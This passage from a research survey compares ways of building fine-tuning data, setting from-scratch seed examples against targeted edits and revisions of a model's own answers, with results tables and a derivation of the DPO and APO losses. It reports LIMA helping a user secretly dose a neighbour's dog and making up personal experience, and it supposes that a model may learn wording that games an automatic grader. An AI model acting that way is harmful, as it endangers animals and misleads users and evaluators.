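Later work has refined the hypothesis and gives more weight to style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of alignment that amounts to restyling and adds it to a base model. The base model had tended to answer directly and was sometimes wrong, but with the restyling it worked through problems in steps and was right more consistently. On one question, opening with "To find" was enough to change its approach. So even if from-scratch examples teach only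 format, the format can affect whether an answer is correct.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information it takes to get good performance out of a model, using the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task, given access to the model. For mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes could be enough to adapt a pretrained model. Tests on intermediate checkpoints showed that, after pretraining, strong performance often required programs of megabytes or even gigabytes, and that later training cut this to less than a kilobyte. A kilobyte of English is roughly 170 words, about the length of one seed example. This supports the idea that a little information can unlock a lot of ability, but it does not show that the information is about style. The reduction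 from megabytes to less than a kilobyte is also a large effect of the later training.

Fine-tuning may sometimes teach content as well, which is one possible reading of the mixed medical results that Xie and colleagues obtained.

The most defensible version of the hypothesis is probably that seed examples are good at selecting behaviour the model could already produce and much less reliable at adding knowledge or skill. Under this version, seed examples can still change which values a model expresses. GPT-3's pretraining data contained many attitudes to beauty, and 80 answers were enough to make one of them more common in its output. Teaching an ideal that appears nowhere in the pretraining data would be a harder test.

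### What the writer can and cannot know

An example written from scratch can show a response that the starting model almost never gives. LIMA's base model did not consistently refuse harmful requests, so its outputs would have included few refusals to edit. Even when the model can produce a usable draft, a writer who hasn't seen it is not influenced by its structure or false claims, though writers also make mistakes.

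The drawback of this freedom is that writers use it differently. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons between answers. That figure is for judging answers, not writing them, but people who disagree about which answer is better will presumably write different ones too. Their instructions also changed during the project. The contractors put helpfulness first while producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A model trained on the demonstrations therefore learned from answers that the contractors who wrote them might later have rated lower.

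Ouyang and colleagues state openly whose preferences the data expressed. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, the researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied many of the prompts. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) notes that Solaiman and Dennison's method is labour-intensive and that the values and experiences of the writers, engineers and evaluators all need consideration. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that their positions came from a US perspective.

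A uniform style guide reduces the differences between writers, but the model then learns the guide's style from the whole dataset. If 80 answers all avoid contractions, the model can't learn from them that contractions are irrelevant. Varying such features on purpose should help, because updates that conflict across examples partly cancel. But in LIMA's early trials, a consistent format made the answers better. A developer may have to choose between a model that performs well in one format and a model that learns what the examples are meant to teach separately from their format.

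Examples written from scratch can also miss the model's actual mistakes. Developers can partly prevent this by choosing prompts the model handles poorly. Solaiman and Dennison added their ten targeted questions after seeing weak results, and Zhou and colleagues added their six structured examples after LIMA had struggled with such requests. Both teams knew which kinds of prompt caused trouble, but their writers could still produce 300 words on a topic without addressing the particular sentence the model gets wrong.

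A user who wanted to quiet a neighbour's dog asked LIMA for something to slip into its food that would "look natural". LIMA's answer recommended an antihistamine and included a claim to have used it on dogs before. The 13 refusals in its training data had not trained it to refuse this malicious request, and filtering first-person answers out of the Stack Exchange data had not stopped it from making up personal experience. An editor who saw this answer would have had two specific faults to correct.

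### Human writers and model writers

Teacher models can now write answers from scratch too, so developers have to decide whether human writers are worth the extra cost. People and models do write different text from the same prompt. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey respondents who use language models, compares answers to an open question about how drone operators should handle people's data.

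| Measure | Human answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 12 | 31 |
| Median number of themes | 1 | 4 |
| Average similarity in meaning within the group | 0.347 | 0.535 |
| Asked for deletion of the data | 29.6% | 11.1% |

Each model answer covered more points than the survey respondents' answers did, but the model answers were more alike and put less emphasis on what many people cared about most. If the same pattern holds for seed examples, answers from a teacher model would each look more complete but would cover a narrower range as a set. But survey respondents have little reason to write at length, and a paid professional with a style guide would write quite differently.

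Human-written answers vary widely in length. The human responses used for fine-tuning in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) averaged just over 18 words, while LIMA's wikiHow answers averaged 1,811 tokens. Knowing that people wrote the examples is therefore of little help in predicting what style a model will learn.

Human-written replies may be better than model-written ones in longer exchanges. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) found that ratings of model-written replies fell over successive turns, while ratings of human replies stayed stable. A developer who checks only single answers could miss this decline. Neither this study nor the drone survey trained a model on the two kinds of answer, so they show differences in the possible training data but not how much of each difference a model would learn.

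In the LessWrong post *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that model-written documents are less diverse and full of recognizable turns of phrase. The post proposes that AI companies pay scholars and moral thinkers from many traditions to write out how they would reason through hard questions. These contributors would also play the assistant in long conversations, which produces text faster than writing essays does. The post reports no experiment, so it provides no evidence that human moral reasoning makes better training data.

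The amount of text would be a serious obstacle. The post suggests 2 gigabytes or more, several hundred times the size of LIMA's dataset. Writing 2 gigabytes at six characters per word and 500 careful words an hour would take one person over 300 years of full-time work, though many people could share it and the conversations would go faster. LIMA's results suggest trying a much smaller set first.

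The proposal also asks for varied answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues kept theirs uniform so that the model would learn one way of responding. If scholars from rival traditions answer the same question differently, SFT moves the model towards a mixture of their answers, so the model may defend one position in one sample and a contrary position in the next. A developer who wants the model to hold a consistent view would have to select among the answers or state in each prompt which tradition the answer should follow.

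## Targeted edits of the model's own answers

Training a model on edits of its own answers requires finding where an answer first goes wrong, changing as little as possible and deciding which tokens to train on. Yakovleva and colleagues combined these steps in a method they call edit-based training. They also trained the same starting model on complete answers from GPT-5, which makes their work one of the few direct comparisons between edited and from-scratch examples.

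The experiments concern instructions about reasoning, the text that a model writes before its final answer. ReasonIF, a benchmark of such instructions, tests whether models can reason only in capitals, without commas, in a particular language, in the JSON data format, within a word limit or with a disclaimer. Some of these rules have little practical use, but they are easy to check and models are bad at following them. The main starting model, Qwen3-32B, followed them 13% of the time.

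### Edit, resume, repeat

The procedure for one training example has four steps:

1. The model writes a complete response to a prompt.
2. An editor finds the first place where the response breaks the instruction and proposes the smallest replacement that would fix it.
3. The model continues from the corrected text, and this continuation replaces everything it had written after the mistake.
4. The editor checks the continuation and corrects the next failure, if there is one. This repeats until the response complies.

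In the third step, the model usually receives only the first token of the replacement that differs from its own text. If it would then return to what it wrote before, the procedure adds more tokens from the replacement, one at a time, until the model continues differently. This is why the corrected spans are so short.

Suppose the instruction is to reason in Chinese and answer in English. The model begins its reasoning in English, so the editor replaces the opening with a little Chinese. If the model slips back into English, the editor corrects it again. Once the model reasons steadily in Chinese, it may give the final answer in Chinese too, so the editor changes the start of that answer to English. The model still writes nearly all of the finished response.

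In these experiments, scripts made the edits involving capitals, commas and word limits, and GPT-5 made those involving languages, disclaimers and malformed JSON.

Training applies the SFT loss only to the edited tokens and uses a KL penalty on the continuations to keep the model close to the starting model.

The method has two forms. In the offline form, the starting model writes all the responses, the editor corrects them once, and the model is then trained on this fixed dataset. In the online form, the model keeps writing new responses as it trains, and the editor corrects the model's current mistakes, much as the expert does in DAgger.

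### Where the loss falls

Yakovleva and colleagues compared both forms with three other ways of training Qwen3-32B. The first was ordinary SFT on every token of the offline form's traces. The second, SFT-GPT, was SFT on complete GPT-5 responses to the same kind of task. The third was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score here depended only on whether the response obeyed the instruction.

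The table gives percentages. The new prompts came from a different dataset but used the same six kinds of instruction. The unseen instructions were of other kinds, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, which the models attempted without any reasoning instruction.

| Training | ReasonIF | New prompts | Unseen instructions | IMO-AnswerBench |
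|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT on whole edited traces | 40 | 57 | 5 | 61 |
| Offline edits | 87 | 97 | 68 | 57 |
| Online edits | 97 | 95 | 34 | 59 |
| GRPO | 64 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| SFT-GPT | 92 | 97 | 63 | 43 |

The two SFT rows show that ordinary fine-tuning on edited answers worked poorly. The model learned the instructions far better from GPT-5's complete answers (92%) than from its own edited answers (40%), although the edited answers did not harm its mathematics.

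The offline form reached 87% using the same edited traces as ordinary SFT, so the difference between their results must come from the loss. The offline form applied the loss only to the edited tokens and added the KL penalty. The penalty cannot explain most of the difference, because the offline form still reached 85% without it. The choice of which tokens to train on therefore mattered at least as much as who wrote the text.

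For word limits, the main correction is the decision to stop reasoning and start the answer, which occurs only once in a long trace. Models trained on whole traces obeyed word limits 7% of the time, while those trained only on the edits obeyed them 99.9% of the time.

Results for Nemotron, a model from NVIDIA, were similar overall. Ordinary SFT reached 50% on ReasonIF, offline edits 79% and online edits 96%. But on the instruction to use only capitals, offline edits did worse than ordinary SFT, at 29% versus 36%.

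SFT-GPT came close to the edit-based methods on instructions but lost 18 points in mathematics. Yakovleva and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between GPT-5's reasoning and Qwen3's. This is plausible, and since GPT-5 also did much of the editing, the offline edits' advantage did not simply come from a better author. But the methods differed in more than the origin of the text. SFT-GPT computed the loss on every token and applied its KL penalty to a separate collection of general instructions, not to the model's reasoning on these tasks. A penalty on Qwen3's own mathematical reasoning might have prevented some of the drop.

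### Better in training, worse on new instructions

Online edits gave the best results on ReasonIF but scored half as high as offline edits on new kinds of instruction. They did nearly as well as offline edits on new prompts, so the problem was specific to new kinds of instruction.

Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that the difference arises as training goes on. Once the model stops making its most common mistakes, the online editor corrects the violations that remain within the six training categories. The offline dataset keeps all the original failures, including basic ones where the model completely ignored an instruction about reasoning. A model that continues to train on corrections of these basic failures may learn something more general about obeying such instructions.

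They didn't test this explanation directly. One test would be to mix the starting model's failures back into the online training data and see whether the score on unseen instructions recovers.

The KL penalty matters here too, because without it the offline form's score on unseen instructions fell from 68% to 30%, although its score on ReasonIF barely changed. A developer who tested only the six trained instructions would have seen little reason to include the penalty and would also have chosen the online form.

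This is an argument against always replacing old corrections in the seed examples with corrections of the latest model's mistakes. The old corrections may still help the model generalize to other prompts, even if it no longer makes the mistakes they correct on the training prompts.

### Correcting the substance of an answer

Commas and capitals are superficial faults, but Yakovleva and colleagues also tried to teach a procedure that should improve the final answer, in which the model writes a draft, checks it against the user's requirement and revises it if it fails. The editor, GPT-5.4, restored missing parts of this procedure and also corrected the content, for example when the model overlooked a violation in its review.

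Qwen3-32B never completed the procedure when asked to before training, but did so in 92% of responses after online training. On the three kinds of requirement that appeared in training, its compliance rose from 85% to 96% when a prompt had just one requirement. On other kinds, it fell slightly from 93% to 91%. The model had learned to follow the steps, but it still missed most of its mistakes. Of 631 first drafts that broke a requirement, it flagged and revised only 18%. When it did revise, it succeeded 62% of the time.

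*InT* (Intervention Training; Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a model's edits of its own failed attempts to improve its mathematical reasoning. The model compared each attempt with a correct reference solution, found the first wrong step and wrote a single step to replace it. Comparing two solutions is easier than solving the problem, so a model can sometimes correct an attempt at a problem that it cannot solve.

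They tested this on 334 problems that a small Qwen3 model had failed in all 128 attempts. The model then tried each problem another 32 times from different starting points.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| The steps before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| The same steps and the original error | 29 | 0.07% |
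| The same steps and the model's correction | 80 | 1.56% |
| The same, but corrected without a reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |

A correction raised the success rate about 22-fold over leaving the error in place, but the rate was still low, and 254 of the 334 problems remained unsolved. Without the reference solution, the model's corrections helped only a little.

Yang and colleagues used SFT on the steps before the error together with the correction, then reinforcement learning. Together, the two stages improved a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench by nearly 14%. The researchers also compared training on the edits with training directly on the reference solutions. With about 1,000 examples and a starting model already strong in mathematics, the edits raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed by more than the reference solutions did. The reference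 solutions are from-scratch examples, so this is a second case where a model learned more from a correction than from the expert's complete answer behind that correction.

### Earlier methods

Training on edits predates reasoning models. In *Second Thoughts are Best*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) taught GPT-2, a small early language model, to repair immoral answers. They took pairs of bad and good answers from existing datasets and used an algorithm to find the minimal sequence of insertions, deletions and replacements that turned one into the other. The model then learned to read the bad answer, write out the edits in words and produce the good answer.

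On one dataset of moral situations, people rated from 1 to 7 how much the model's edited answers improved on the bad ones. The average was 2.48 for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.80 for training on edits. Many of the edited answers were too generic for the situation, so Liu and colleagues added reinforcement learning to make them fit, which raised the rating to 4.85. The sequences of edits also helped the model transfer to other datasets. But the bad answers were not the model's own, and the model learned to repair an answer it was shown rather than to answer well the first time.

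*Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the current approach with a method called FIGA. Alpaca-7B, a small assistant, answered a large set of prompts. When its answer was poor and the dataset had a good reference answer, ChatGPT used the reference to revise Alpaca's answer with as few changes as possible. This produced about 17,000 examples.

FIGA then compares each original with its revision and gives every token a weight. Tokens that the revision added or substituted get a weight of 1, so training makes them more likely. Tokens that it removed or replaced get a penalty of 0.5. Unchanged tokens get a weight of 0.

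Guo and colleagues also ran the method with the reference answers in place of the revisions. A reward model scored the references much higher, at an average of 3.94 against 1.78 for the revisions. The references were also further from Alpaca's own answers, at about 76 word changes against 39. Yet the revisions were better training examples. The model trained on them averaged 34.9 across seven measures, against 31.1 for the model trained on the references.

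More than half of that gain came from one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common misconceptions. The model trained on revisions scored 42.0, and the one trained on references scored 26.7. The differences on the other measures were small, but all favoured the revisions.

The token weights also affected the results. When Guo and colleagues gave unchanged tokens a weight of 0.3, the average fell from 34.9 to 33.0. Removing the penalty on bad tokens lowered it only to 34.2. Penalizing every removed token lowered it to 28.1, so the method penalizes only those to which the model had given a probability above roughly 0.55. A removed word is often harmless, and the editor may have dropped it to make room for something else.

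### Human editors

Programs and models did the editing in all of the experiments above. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) instead hired 18 professionally trained writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The resulting collection, LAMP, contains 8,035 edits, or between seven and eight per paragraph of about 200 words.

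The writers assigned each edit to one of seven categories: cliché, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. The categories came from an earlier study with eight writers, and almost every edit fit one of them. The writers earned $100 for editing 25 paragraphs, or $4 per paragraph, and the work took about three hours.

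Chakrabarty and colleagues put some of the edits into prompts as examples, so that a model could find and rewrite similar faults. Expert readers preferred the writers' edits to the models' edits, and the models' edits to the unedited paragraphs. A few good edits can therefore guide a model in making many more.

It takes annotators less effort to mark faults in an answer than to fix them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to highlight what they liked and disliked in pairs of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and to explain why. The model then revised the disliked passages. Highlighting and explaining took the annotators only 9% longer than just choosing the better answer.

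However, neither human judges nor an automatic evaluator found any improvement in the model after ordinary SFT on the 277 revised answers. Preference training on both the revised and original answers did improve it. The dataset was small, but the failure of SFT is consistent with what happened to Qwen3-32B when the loss covered every token of an edited trace.

### Learning from users' edits

Users of writing and coding assistants often correct model outputs for their own purposes. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train on these corrections, which cost a developer nothing to produce.

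The difficulty is that users often stop before the answer is as good as it could be. Misra and colleagues describe this mathematically. Suppose that, whatever the assistant writes, a user's edit has at least a probability γ of producing the ideal answer. Under some assumptions about how users edit, chiefly that they tend to move answers towards the ideal, one round of editing shrinks the distance to ideal behaviour by at least this much:

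distance(edited answers, ideal) ≤ (1 − γ) × distance(original answers, ideal)

If γ is 0.9, SFT on the edits can remove most of the distance. If γ is 0.1, up to 90% of the distance may remain, and collecting more edits of the same kind won't remove it. Repeating the editing and retraining with each improved model would lower that 90% bound to about 12% after 20 rounds, if the retraining were perfect.

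Misra and colleagues replaced human users with a language model, which edited summaries and emails written by Llama 3.1 8B. The edits followed preferences hidden from Llama, such as a brief style or bullet points. A thorough user applied all the relevant preferences in each edit, while a casual one applied only some. After training, they measured how much a thorough user still had to edit, as a fraction of the answer's length.

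| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, casual edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, casual edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on edited answers | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO, edited over original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the bound suggests, SFT worked much better for summaries when the edits were thorough and hardly helped when they were casual. DPO assumes only that the edited answer is better than the original, so it suits partial edits, but it made summaries worse in one case. Combining the two losses worked very well for summaries but no better than DPO for emails. Misra and colleagues also trained several models in different ways and let an algorithm choose among them according to how much users edited their answers. This was the most reliable approach across the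 four settings, though not the best in any of them.

Real users would add a problem the simulation leaves out. The method treats an unedited answer as one that needed no correction, but people also leave answers unedited because they are busy or haven't noticed a mistake, such as a date the assistant made up. Users also edit for their own purposes. If a user deletes an awkward but honest caveat from a sales pitch, the developer gets a well-formed example that teaches the model to omit such caveats.

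### When the first error is hard to find

A script can reliably find the first comma in a text, but finding the first bad inference is much harder. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) found that leading models struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when given the correct solution. Models did better when they first wrote a corrected version that stayed close to the student's own work and then used it to look for the error.

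*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step a checker rejects may be a consequence of an earlier step that looked plausible. An editor who corrects only the later step leaves the cause in place. Yang and colleagues' method would then make the hidden error more likely, because SFT also trains the model on the steps before the correction.

Faults of tone or judgement may have no single place to correct. CH-Wang and colleagues had several annotators mark faults in the same answers and found almost no agreement on the exact passages. They don't regard this as real disagreement, since the annotators didn't have to mark every fault. Even so, two editors working on the same flattering or evasive answer could easily produce quite different training examples.

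### When the whole approach is wrong

A targeted edit keeps most of the model's answer, so it makes sense only when most of the answer is worth keeping. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), which examines how models simulate running computer programs, gives each failure two labels, one for the statement where the reasoning first diverged and one for why the reasoning as a whole went wrong. An edit addresses the first divergence directly, but it addresses the overall problem only if the model reasons differently afterwards.

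The amount of correct text before the first error varies widely. In the failed attempts that Yang and colleagues studied, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step. In *PhysElite* (2026), a test of olympiad physics, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B made its first error in the first step 96.8% of the time, and even Claude Opus 4.6 made its first error at step 2.48 on average. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues counted short segments of text and the physics test counted steps of a derivation. But an editor of the small model's physics answers would have almost nothing to preserve.

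Editing can still work when the error is at the start of an answer. Changing "No" to "Probably" at the beginning of the Lisbon answer can change everything that follows, because the model is able to continue a hedged answer. The edit fails when the model cannot carry out the better approach after starting it.

Text without an identifiable error can also be a poor starting point. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model solved 40 problems when it started from scratch and 31 when it kept the supposedly correct steps of its failed attempt. The difference may be chance, since success rates were around a tenth of a percent. It may also mean that some of those attempts were already unlikely to succeed before they contained a false statement.

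### What the editor adds and leaves out

Minimal edits leave less room for an author's style than complete answers do, but the training loss concentrates on the words the editor supplies. An editor's habit that affects a few of those words therefore has a large influence on what the model learns.

Yakovleva and colleagues' script for word limits has a rule of this kind. If the model used less than a fifth of its allowance, the script forced it to keep reasoning. This may be a sensible way to stop the model from obeying the limit by not thinking at all. But a word limit doesn't normally imply a minimum, and the model learned one from the script's edits.

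Human editors also follow rules. One writer who worked with Chakrabarty and colleagues preferred "amplified" to "seemed to amplify" unless there was some specific doubt about the action. This is good advice for fiction, but if applied carelessly to factual answers, it would remove hedges that a developer might be trying to teach. In another edit, a writer improved a bland restaurant scene by adding a specific detail, that the narrator's mother had died two years earlier. The editor was free to invent this in fiction, but SFT on similar edits to factual answers would teach a model to make things up.

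Edits can teach a model behaviour that it never shows on its own. Qwen3-32B never reasoned in JSON when asked to, so GRPO had no successful response to reinforce, and its score stayed at zero. Offline edits raised the score to 75% and online edits to 95%. But the model could already write JSON and only had to learn to use it for reasoning. If a model lacks the underlying ability, the editor has to supply more of the answer, until little of the model's own text is left. Yakovleva and colleagues' limit of ten rounds removes such cases from the dataset, but it also means the model gets no training on the instructions it finds hardest.

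An editor also looks only for the failures the task defines, so they would probably not have added the domestic violence hotline that Solaiman and Dennison's writer thought of.

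## Pairing an answer with its revision or with a fresh answer

SFT on an edited answer doesn't use the text the editor removed, but preference training can use the original answer as the rejected one in a pair. The preferred answer can be a revision of the original or a fresh answer, and it matters how much the two differ in ways unrelated to what the pair is meant to teach.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the DPO loss from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on preferences, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model before this training. For a reward r, the model P that best balances these two aims satisfies

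P(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where β sets the cost of moving away from the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β log(P / P_ref) + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. What remains is an implicit reward, which measures how much training has raised an answer's probability:

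r̂(y) = β log [P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]

If y_w is the better answer and y_l the worse one, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l))

where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)). Its gradient is

∇L = −β × σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) × [∇ log P(y_w | x) − ∇ log P(y_l | x)]

The bracket contains the SFT update for the better answer minus that for the worse one. The factor σ(…) in front of it starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

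### What cancels within a pair

The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Suppose an editor changes only "will be dry" to "should be dry" in the original Lisbon answer. Every token up to "your wedding day" then has the same preceding text in both answers, so it contributes the same gradient to both halves of the bracket, and these contributions cancel exactly.

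At the first changed token, the preceding text is still the same. The SFT update on the logits is 1 − p_k for the answer's own token and −p_k for every other token. When one such update is subtracted from the other, all the probabilities drop out:

(update for "should") − (update for "will") = +1 on "should", −1 on "will", 0 on everything else

The pair therefore isolates the correction without anyone having to mark it, much as an edit-only loss does. Training on the pair also explicitly penalizes the old word.

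After that point, the cancellation is only approximate. The words "be dry" end both answers, but they follow "should" in one and "will" in the other, so their probabilities differ slightly. In the edited answer from the earlier table, the first change is the opening word, so nothing cancels exactly. But the sentence about June being a dry month is probably about equally likely after either opening, and most of its gradient should still cancel.

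A fresh answer usually diverges from the original at the first word and stays different. In the Lisbon answer written from scratch, the tent and the other incidental choices affect the gradient along with the added caution, and a single pair doesn't indicate which difference made the answer better.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) attribute the differences between two answers to three sources: the behaviour people prefer, shallow features that happen to accompany it in the data, and random variation in wording. Random variation slows learning but averages out over enough pairs, while shallow features do not average out. If GPT-4 writes every better answer and a small model writes every worse one, the small model can lower its loss by learning to sound like GPT-4.

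### Corrections by hand

Yu and colleagues studied models that describe images and often mention things that are not there. They had annotators correct the false segments in answers from a model called Muffin. The dataset covered about 1,400 prompts, and its answers averaged 64 words and between two and three corrected segments. In training, they weighted tokens in corrected segments more heavily than the rest and divided by the total weight so that longer answers gained no advantage.

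On a test of image descriptions, 50.5% of Muffin's answers mentioned nonexistent objects, compared with 12.2% of the final model's. The rate for a competing model trained on 10,000 human preferences was 38.1%. The corrections don't account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also fine-tuned on human-labelled questions about images and stopped cropping the training images. They report that the extra fine-tuning alone significantly reduced false descriptions.

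Meta also used human revisions to develop its Llama 3.1 models. According to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024), Meta seems to have focused more on greatly improving the answer than on keeping the revision similar to the original.

### When both answers lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. If the better answer becomes half as likely and the worse one a hundredth as likely, the loss still falls, from 0.69 to 0.52 with β at 0.1. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may be worse than either answer. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss can reach its optimum just by driving the worse answer's probability to zero.

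One common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the better answer. Cho and colleagues calculate that, at common settings, this loss pushes up the better answer's probability at least ten times as hard as DPO does. For an edited answer, adding the loss would largely undo the benefit of pairing, since the model would again be training on all the unedited text.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose instead to choose the direction in which each answer's probability should move. They call their family of losses Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) and test two versions:

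- APO-zero: L = −σ(r̂(y_w)) + σ(r̂(y_l))
- APO-down: L = σ(r̂(y_w)) − σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l))

APO-zero raises the probability of the better answer in a pair and lowers that of the worse one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the worse one more. The choice depends on how the better answers compare with what the model already writes. APO-zero suits pairs whose better answer is better than the model's own. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10 and the pairs consist of an 8 and a 6, raising the probability of the 8 could make the model worse, so APO-down fits better.

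### Revisions against fresh answers

The same researchers ran a nearly controlled comparison of revised and from-scratch answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant from Meta, and had it answer 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Each answer became the worse one in a pair. For one dataset, GPT-4-turbo revised that answer to produce the better one, a method they call Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). For another, GPT-4-turbo wrote the better answer without seeing the model's attempt. After filtering, each dataset had about 29,000 pairs.

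The prompts, the starting model, the worse answers and the writer of the better answers were therefore essentially the same. Some differences remained because the reviser was told to reason before writing and to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and the researchers discarded revisions that changed the length too much.

They trained for 18 passes over each dataset and tested the model after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers from existing benchmarks. The table shows the best change from the starting model, in percentage points, on two releases of the test with different questions. KTO-pair is another preference loss, which tends to raise the better answer's probability.

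| Training loss | Revisions, June 2024 | Fresh answers, June 2024 | Revisions, August 2024 | Fresh answers, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO-zero | +7.65 | −1.70 | +5.95 | −4.85 |
| APO-down | −1.05 | −6.50 | −1.20 | +1.65 |
| DPO | +0.55 | −5.00 | +5.05 | −3.10 |
| KTO-pair | +2.15 | −1.20 | +4.65 | +2.25 |
| SFT on the better answers | +0.65 | +2.45 | +2.70 | +5.05 |

Revisions did better than fresh answers in seven of the eight comparisons between preference losses. With APO-zero on the June questions, the gap was more than nine points, even though GPT-4-turbo wrote both sets of better answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences between the answers in the fresh pairs. The probabilities of better and worse answers changed in very similar ways during training on the two datasets, so a developer who tracked only these probabilities would not have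 noticed that one model was improving and the other was getting worse.

The +7.65 figure overstates the gain because it comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the test itself. The average over all 18 was +2.93 for revisions and −2.72 for fresh answers. The June test has 988 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The gap between the datasets is too large to dismiss as noise, but some of the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

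About half of the 7.65 points came from one source of questions, TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 34% to 49%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell from 44% to 39%. The revisions probably didn't teach the model that many trivia facts. It probably became better at producing answers it had already learned, or at wording them so that the automatic grader marked them correct.

The revisions also changed more than the name "edit" suggests. Tokens found in both the original and the revision made up only 43% of the tokens found in either, compared with 24% for fresh answers and 39% for two answers sampled from the model itself. In one example, the original said that two of five restaurants in a table were in Paris, and GPT-4-turbo corrected this to three. But it also reworded most of the answer, added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital and dropped the closing question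 to the user. Many of these revisions are closer to rewritten examples than to edited ones, so the experiment does not show how well minimal edits would work.

### Why SFT reverses the result

Under SFT, the fresh answers raised the score on the August questions by up to 5.05 points, compared with 2.70 for revisions. Fresh answers also did better on the June test, but that comparison is less trustworthy. The published SFT results for revisions on that test have the same best score, average and spread as those for a different dataset, in which the better answers were the model's own samples. The August results for the two datasets differ, so a copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

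The reversal makes sense given how each loss treats the rest of the answer. SFT trains on all of the better answer, so a fresh answer from GPT-4-turbo gives the model more of the stronger author's work to imitate than a revision, which keeps passages the model would have written anyway. A preference loss largely cancels those passages, so keeping them does little harm. With a fresh answer, the preference loss also pushes the model away from its own text wherever the two answers differ, including where the model's version was fine.

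In a separate test, SFT on the revisions lengthened the model's answers by about 6,100 characters on average, compared with 1,900 for SFT on fresh answers. An increase that large suggests a problem in training beyond the choice of text, so the size of the SFT gap is uncertain.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tried a cheaper option, in which GPT-4-turbo only judged which of two samples from the model was better. With DPO, these pairs raised the June score by up to 4.00 points, far more than revisions did, and raised the August score about as much as revisions did. They also produced the largest gain on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges open-ended answers. That gain was 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for the best result with revisions. A developer planning to use ordinary DPO would have had little reason to pay for revisions.

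All of these results come from one small model released in 2024. A larger model might be less affected by the stylistic differences in fresh pairs, or its drafts might need less revision.

### A later test in mathematics

In a more recent experiment, *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correct its own failed solutions. The model attempted each mathematics problem twice. If both attempts failed, it received a failed attempt and the correct final answer, and wrote a corrected solution. The researchers kept the correction only if its reasoning, with the final answer removed, led the model to the right result. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs with the correction as the preferred answer and the failed attempt as the rejected one, along with ordinary pairs from problems where one attempt had succeeded.

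| Training | Average score on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Ordinary pairs only, no corrections | 21.7 |
| Corrections written with the failed attempt in view | 22.2 |
| Solutions written from the final answer alone | 18.0 |
| SFT on the corrections, no pairs | 11.0 |

The gap between 22.2 and 18.0 agrees with the CLAIR result, and here the same model wrote the solutions in both cases. But a model that knows only the final answer may invent reasoning to reach it, so the fresh solutions may simply have been worse. Seeing the failed attempt also helped much less than the gap suggests, because training without any corrections reached 21.7.

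SFT on the corrections left the model well below its starting score. This was worse than the result CH-Wang and colleagues got, where SFT on their revised answers brought no improvement.

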